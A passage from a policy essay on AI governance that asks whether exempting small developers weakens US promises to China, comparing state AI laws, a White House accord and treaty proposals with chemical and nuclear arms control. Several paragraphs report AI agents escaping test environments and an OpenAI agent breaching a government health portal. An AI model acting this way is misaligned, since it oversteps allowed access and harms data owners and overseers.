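The California, New York and Illinois laws can therefore support a promise to China only if the federal government relies on them, and they would be a weak basis for one. The federal government cannot order California's attorney general to enforce SB 53, and it cannot stop a state legislature from repealing its own law. The FRONTIER Act would override much of all three laws. Yet under international law, the United States is responsible for the conduct of state officials as well as federal ones. If the federal government had promised due care and California's officials ignored a known danger,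 China could hold the United States responsible.

The EU is better placed to make promises to a rival, because it can conclude international agreements and the Commission itself enforces the rules on general-purpose models. But the AI Act excludes military systems and leaves national security to the member states.

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures in force since August 2023, have no general exemption by size. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, although Chinese rules on particular services may use other tests. A company of any size that develops a model without offering it to the public is outside the Interim Measures. A Chinese promise that relied on them would have much the same gap for unreleased models as the American state laws.

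### The accord with six companies

The United States has come closest to a promise about named companies in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to:

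- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess it;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all this.

The accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage from the accord about "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", but only the six companies that signed have committed themselves, and Safe Superintelligence, for example, is not one of them.

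On December 3, administration officials met the companies to set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for their controls by December 31. They committed to having minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

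The companies made these promises to the American government and public, not to China. Washington could still tell Beijing about them, and Beijing could easily check whether each company had announced an auditor. Beijing would find it harder to judge the audit's value, because the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. From a rival's point of view, the promises' main weakness is that a company could withdraw without legal penalty. Exempting other developers from state law does not affect what the six companies have agreed to do.

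### The dialogue with China

The US–China dialogue on AI has so far produced an agreement to talk and to set up a channel for incidents. Trump and Xi agreed to the intergovernmental dialogue in May 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there would be a protocol, particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models." The two sides held their first AI talks in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's state visit that month, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the governments would hold the next round in November and set up the incident channel.

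The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Bessent said in November he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported.

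Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. At the Asia-Pacific summit there the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It is unclear whether the formal round of AI talks took place that month.

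An incident channel can carry only what each government knows. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

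Triolo proposes asking only major companies to report, so he evidently does not think the channel needs reports from every developer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A government would probably hear about such an attack from the hospital, whichever developer caused it.

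Exemptions matter more for near misses. If an agent escapes from a startup's test environment and the startup stops it before it does any damage, there is no victim to report it. A startup that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations does not have to report the escape to California, New York or Illinois. The US government could therefore honestly promise to warn China of every incident it knew about and still fail to warn it of this one.

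The protocol that Bessent described in May would be much harder to reconcile with the exemptions. To keep dangerous models away from non-state actors, a government would have to stop developers of every size from publishing the models' parameters or letting someone steal them. The three state laws don't prohibit even the largest companies from publishing parameters. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent still saw the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as a possible subject for future talks.

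### How little the covered developers must do

One could object that the exemptions hardly matter, because a rival wants restraint and American law mostly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers write their own safety frameworks, and New York dropped its ban on deploying unreasonably risky models before the ban took effect. Ending every exemption in the state laws would give China many more documents but wouldn't rule out much dangerous conduct.

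The incidents of 2026 support the objection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond a test environment. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. These companies are among the largest AI developers, the kind that SB 53's heavier tier is aimed at. However, known incidents are a biased sample, because a developer with no duty to report an incident may keep it quiet. The lack of similar stories about small companies is therefore weak evidence of how often they have incidents.

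The objection is weaker for rules that go beyond disclosure, such as the EU's duty to reduce systemic risks or the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act. The more a law restrains the developers it covers, the more a rival loses when the law exempts others.

Disclosure can also be useful to foreign governments. *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi co-wrote, predicts that many of them will want confidence that a model has had suitable safety testing before they allow it to be deployed, and incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. Even a promise of due care is easier to believe if the government making it can produce evidence about the developers it covers. The state laws require no such evidence from developers below the compute threshold.

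### How exemptions weaken a promise

The most direct argument that exemptions weaken a state's promise is that exempt developers catch up. On most measures, the best open-weight models trail the leading models by only a few months, and some were probably trained below the American compute threshold. A state may therefore keep a promise about six named companies, but the promise becomes less valuable to the rival if other developers can do what worried it. The state could add those developers to the list, but it would first have to know about them.

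Small risks also add up. Suppose that a country has 20 uncovered developers, and that each has an independent 2% chance of crossing an agreed line in a given year. These numbers are invented. The chance that at least one crosses it is:

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

With five such developers, the chance is just under 10%. If the promise lasts five years, the chance for the group of 20 rises to about 87%. To keep the group's one-year chance at 5%, the government would have to reduce each developer's chance to about 0.26%, or one in 390.

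The assumption of independence matters because 20 startups that build on the same downloaded model may share its flaws. If they always failed together, the chance of a breach in any one year would be only 2%, but a breach would involve all 20.

If the government promises that certain companies will stop a line of research, those companies can comply while the work continues elsewhere. Their researchers can resign and pursue it at a startup, which is easy in California because the state voids most noncompete agreements. A company could also sell the project to a buyer the promise doesn't cover. This problem is worst for training methods and smaller models, because a research team is easier to move than the tens of thousands of chips that larger models need.

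Finally, a rival may suspect that the gap is deliberate, because a government could evade its own promise by letting an exempt laboratory do the work. This suspicion is reasonable under the rules on attribution, since general funding does not by itself make a laboratory's conduct the state's own. The rival would have to prove that officials had directed or controlled the particular project. American officials could have the same worry about a Chinese state-owned company.

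A government that is keeping an agreement with a rival might have trouble proving it. California has no register of frontier developers, and New York's list will include only the large ones. If China asked whether a secretive startup was training a dangerous model, the US government might not know. A rival that expects the worst may then hold back on its own commitments.

### Why a narrow promise may be worth more

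These arguments assume, perhaps wrongly, that many developers the law doesn't cover could cross the line. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms at the frontier in 2025. If only two of the 20 hypothetical developers had the chips and skills to cross the line, the yearly chance of a breach would be 4%, not 33%.

The share of the risk that comes from large developers also matters. Suppose that six large companies are covered and each has a 5% chance of crossing the line in a year, because they run the largest experiments, while 20 small, exempt companies each have a 0.1% chance. The chance that at least one company crosses the line is about 26% for the large group and about 2% for the small group. On these figures, a government would do better to focus on the six large companies.

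Whether exempting small developers weakens a state's promise depends on what the state promises to prevent. Few developers could start a training run ten times as large as today's biggest, but many could download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. A promise to prevent the removal of safeguards would therefore need to account for small developers.

A narrow promise is also easier to check. A rival can watch six well-known companies by following their publications, model releases and data centre construction, which is visible in satellite images. It cannot do the same for every startup and university, so it might find a promise that covers them all less reassuring.

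Promising too much can damage a state's credibility. At the 33% figure, a government that guaranteed the conduct of everyone on its territory would expect to break that promise about once every three years. A rival probably wouldn't believe the guarantee. If it did, the first breach might make it doubt the promises the government could keep as well.

Some analysts expect only modest results from the dialogue for similar reasons. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the relationship allows. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal is to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them.

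A government may also have other ways to control developers that its AI laws exempt. Biden based his 2023 reporting requirement, which had no revenue test, on the Korean War-era Defense Production Act. A later president could try the same if Congress keeps that law in force. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also apply to frontier developers with no revenue, but Congress has not passed the bill.

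Control of chips is the most promising of these powers for large training runs, which need thousands of chips for weeks or months. The government could require data-centre operators to report large customers, and could then find an exempt developer before its run finished. Such reports would not cover a company fine-tuning a downloaded model on eight chips of its own.

The Commerce Department has shown that it can act quickly on chips. On November 16 it restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule took effect three days later and requires licences for shipments to five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using American chips there.

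But that rule restrains a rival's companies and exempts those headquartered in the United States. China has little reason so far to think Washington would use similar powers against an American startup. When Trump signed the accord in September, he said AI companies should police themselves.

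## How arms-control treaties and AI treaty proposals treat small actors

Arms-control treaties also reduce the burden on small actors, by exempting them from reports and inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a small laboratory work with nerve agents without declaring itself, but it bans everyone from making chemical weapons in any quantity. The American AI laws exempt small developers from reporting too, but they have no comparable ban that applies to everyone.

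### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The *Chemical Weapons Convention* took effect in 1997, and almost every country belongs to it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks compliance. Under Article I, each member promises never to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. The article sets no minimum quantity.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks can store tonnes of chlorine, but one canister meant for gassing a crowd is a chemical weapon. The rule also covers chemicals that aren't on the treaty's lists. Members added the Novichok nerve agents to the strictest list only in 2020, two years after the poisonings in Salisbury, England, but the convention already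 banned their use as weapons.

Article VII extends the ban to private individuals and companies. Each state must use criminal law to prohibit anyone on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do, and must apply that law to its own citizens abroad. A startup or a university chemist is therefore bound as fully as a large manufacturer.

Size matters only for routine checks. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, roughly by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them, and each has its own quantities:

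| Chemicals | Site must be declared above | Routine inspections above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin and mustard gas | 100 g a year, for research or medical use | 100 g a year |
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kg a year | 10 kg a year |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg a year | 1 tonne a year |
| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |

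A country may also hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and most production has to take place at a single small facility. Other approved facilities can make up to 10 kg a year each.

The declaration thresholds in the first and last rows differ by a factor of 300,000, and none of the thresholds depends on a company's revenue. Biden's executive order came closer to this approach than the US state laws do, because it had a separate threshold for models trained on biological data.

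A plant must declare a Schedule 2 chemical if it exceeded the threshold quantity in any of the past three years or expects to do so next year. California's revenue test, by contrast, uses only the previous year's revenue.

Even above the thresholds, inspections are fairly rare. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals together, the yearly maximum for a country is three inspections plus 5% of the number of its declared sites, or 20 inspections, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites would receive at most eight inspections a year.

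The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections even of laboratories that fall below all its thresholds. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state gets as little as 12 hours' notice, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW Executive Council can stop the inspection. However, no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

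### The Small Quantities Protocol

In the nuclear system, an exemption for states with little nuclear material also removed the means of checking who qualified for it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, meaning they must report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and allow it to carry out inspections. For the many such states that have hardly any nuclear material, the IAEA introduced the Small Quantities Protocol, whose standard text dates from 1974. A state qualified if its material stayed below set amounts and none of it was in a nuclear facility, such as a reactor.

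The protocol suspended most reporting and all inspections (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia 2022, *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*). A state did not even have to send an initial list of its nuclear material, so the IAEA could not verify that the state qualified and had to accept its claim unless other information cast doubt on it.

The IAEA first noted the problem in its safeguards report for 2003. In February 2005 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called the protocol "a remaining weakness in the safeguards system", according to the Arms Control Association. The IAEA's *Board Moves to Strengthen Nuclear Safeguards System* reports that the protocols were in force in 76 states that year.

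Saudi Arabia's protocol caused particular concern, although few people thought the country was trying to build a bomb. Saudi Arabia signed it on June 16, 2005, three days after the IAEA's Board of Governors met with the weaknesses of such protocols on its agenda. The agency was then investigating whether several countries, including Saudi Arabia, had bought from the secret nuclear supply network run by the Pakistani official Abdul Qadeer Khan. Fox News' *IAEA Exempts Saudis From Nuke Inspections* reported that the Saudis had resisted Western pressure to allow some monitoring, and that the board approved the deal despite misgivings because it had no choice.

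The board changed the rules on September 20, 2005. IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) describes the main changes:

- A state with an existing or planned nuclear facility can no longer have a protocol.
- A state must report its nuclear material at the start, and must notify the agency as soon as it decides to build a facility.
- The agency can inspect.

The revision kept the quantity limits. Small states still have much less paperwork than large ones, and can combine several reports into one annual report. But the IAEA can now check whether they qualify for the lighter rules.

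The board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia counted 26 states that still had the old text in April 2022, out of 96 with protocols in operation. By the end of 2024, 15 still had it, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about whether those states keep their safeguards commitments. Saudi Arabia did not give up its protocol until 2024. By then it wanted to enrich uranium, and its crown prince had said for years that it would develop nuclear weapons if Iran did, as VOA reported.

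An AI treaty with a similar exemption could be just as slow to fix, because each state would have to agree to the change. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia also argue that a state gains from giving up the old protocol, since inspections help reassure neighbours and rivals that it has no secret nuclear work. A government could likewise gain from letting a rival verify what its smaller AI developers were doing.

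### A reporting threshold is not an exemption from a ban

Neither treaty lets a small actor make a weapon. A state with the old protocol still could not lawfully build a nuclear bomb, because the protocol suspended only safeguards procedures. The AI laws are different:

| Treaty or law | Ban that applies at any size | What small actors avoid | Can officials check a small actor? |
|---|---|---|---|
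| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, on chemical weapons | Declarations and routine inspections | Yes, by challenge inspection |
| Small Quantities Protocol, 1974 text | Yes, on nuclear weapons | Most reports and all inspections | No |
| Small Quantities Protocol, 2005 text | Yes, on nuclear weapons | Many detailed procedures | Yes |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | None on dangerous models | All duties below 10^26 operations | No specific power |
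| EU AI Act | On certain uses, but not on dangerous models as such | Systemic-risk duties below 10^25 operations | Yes, for general-purpose models |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | None on dangerous models | All duties below 10^26 operations, and emergency orders | No specific power |

The three state laws set reporting thresholds but do not ban training or releasing a dangerous model. Lowering the thresholds would therefore give officials more information but would not create a ban.

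The FRONTIER Act exempts developers below its compute threshold from a prohibition, because its emergency orders could not apply to them. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks has a similar exemption, but the Commission can remove it by designating a smaller model. The EU also bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, whatever the size of the company.

This distinction lets a country keep exemptions for startups and still make a commitment that covers everyone in its territory. For example, Congress could make it a crime for anyone to publish a model knowing that it gives expert help with chemical weapons, while requiring safety frameworks and audits only from large companies.

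The 2005 protocol also offers a simple model for fixing the reporting rules. A frontier developer with little revenue could send the state a short notice when it decided to train a model above the compute threshold, and officials could have the right to check it. The notice might take a day to write. The state would learn about secretive, well-funded laboratories that California's law may miss, but it still would not know about developers below the compute threshold.

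### Three designs for an AI treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes some of the lowest limits. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until it can be done safely. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

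The agreement would also ban clusters larger than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these NVIDIA chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% of that speed a cluster of the largest unmonitored size could perform:

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year

A cluster just under the size limit would take about five years to reach the banned level of 10^24, or two and a half in 8-bit arithmetic. But it could pass the lower threshold of 10^22 in 18 days, so the cluster limit does much more to enforce the upper threshold. Several small clusters might also train one model together over the internet. Twenty of them could reach 10^24 in about three months, though slow connections would probably make it take longer.

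To check compliance, governments would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and challenge inspections, and would track new chips from the factory. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the monitoring.

The agreement would exempt only developers with small training runs and small clusters, in any country. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join because they think an agreement between only the United States and China would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions.

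Researchers would face heavy restrictions on training new models. A university could train a model with 1 billion parameters on 1.6 trillion tokens without approval, but training one with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take 8.4 × 10^22 operations and require approval. A new training run the size of Ai2's OLMo 2 32B, which took about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, would be illegal. Many university clusters would have to move into monitored facilities. People could keep using existing models.

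The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, which can make AI more capable without larger training runs. This restriction most resembles the chemical weapons ban, because a researcher with a few chips could break it. Governments would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce it. It could affect academics more than the limits on computing would.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up beneficial uses of AI, impose costs on industry, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they think racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous. They also accept that governments do not yet have the political will for the plan.

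*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a more adjustable system, in which an international agency modelled on the IAEA would oversee AI training and use and agree on compute limits with the signatories. The limits would have legal force in each country, and the agency could lower them as algorithms improved. International safety standards could start at a second, lower threshold, exempting developers below it. The custodians of computing hardware would report its use, and the hardware would also send reports directly to the agency.

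A university that rented its computing might have little paperwork under this system, because the hardware's custodian would do the reporting. Its main risk would be that the limit could later be lowered, which could stop work that was legal when it began. Export controls would deny high-end hardware to countries that stayed outside the system.

A treaty could instead bind only the largest developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stresses how few companies can do frontier training runs, which is an argument for this narrower scope. For example, the United States and China could each list the companies that had trained a model with more than 10^27 operations, and agree on the auditors. This would exempt startups, universities and smaller open-weight developers such as Mistral, and academic research would cost no more than it does now. Each government could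 monitor the other's companies through audits and satellite images of their data centres.

That treaty would be the easiest of the three to negotiate but would probably become outdated the fastest. Under the middle estimates of algorithmic progress, developers with a tenth of the listed companies' compute could match those companies' current models in one to two years, so the two governments would have to keep adding developers to the list.

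### Where the chemical and nuclear comparison fails

Inspectors can weigh a state's uranium and compare the result with its records, so a stolen kilogram would show up as a discrepancy. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so no similar check would reveal the theft. Even Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would fit on an ordinary hard drive, since it would take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter.

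A quantity threshold also works best when a small amount can do only limited harm. A hundred grams of sarin is extremely dangerous, but it cannot turn into a tonne. A model can be copied thousands of times, limited only by the number of chips available to run the copies, so a treaty cannot safely ignore even one copy of a published model.

The compute needed for a given AI capability falls from year to year, unlike the lethal dose of a nerve agent. At the same middle estimates, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in two to four years, and a developer could then reach it just below MIRI's strict limit. Scher and colleagues recognise that models trained at their threshold will become more capable, which is one reason they would restrict algorithmic research and let governments change the limits.

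An exemption for whole countries would be harder to design for AI than for nuclear material. A state's nuclear material can be counted on its territory, but a developer in a country with no advanced chips can rent them in another country. A small-quantities protocol for AI would therefore have to count the computing that a state's developers use abroad.

The convention's test of purpose is also difficult to apply to AI. Someone who fills a shell with sarin has an obvious aim, but a company may train a model to help chemists and find only later that it can help poisoners. A ban limited to people who know what their model can do might discourage small developers from testing. A ban on the capability itself would force them to pay for tests, the burden the exemptions are meant to avoid. Governments could reduce the problem by testing small developers' most capable models for free before release.

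The comparison with arms control works best for chips, which are physical, expensive and made by only a few companies. Governments could count them much as they count nuclear equipment, so a treaty on large training runs could exempt small clusters at little risk, provided governments kept lowering the treaty's limits. A treaty against publishing dangerous models would have to cover small developers too, because a model could not be recalled after even one release.
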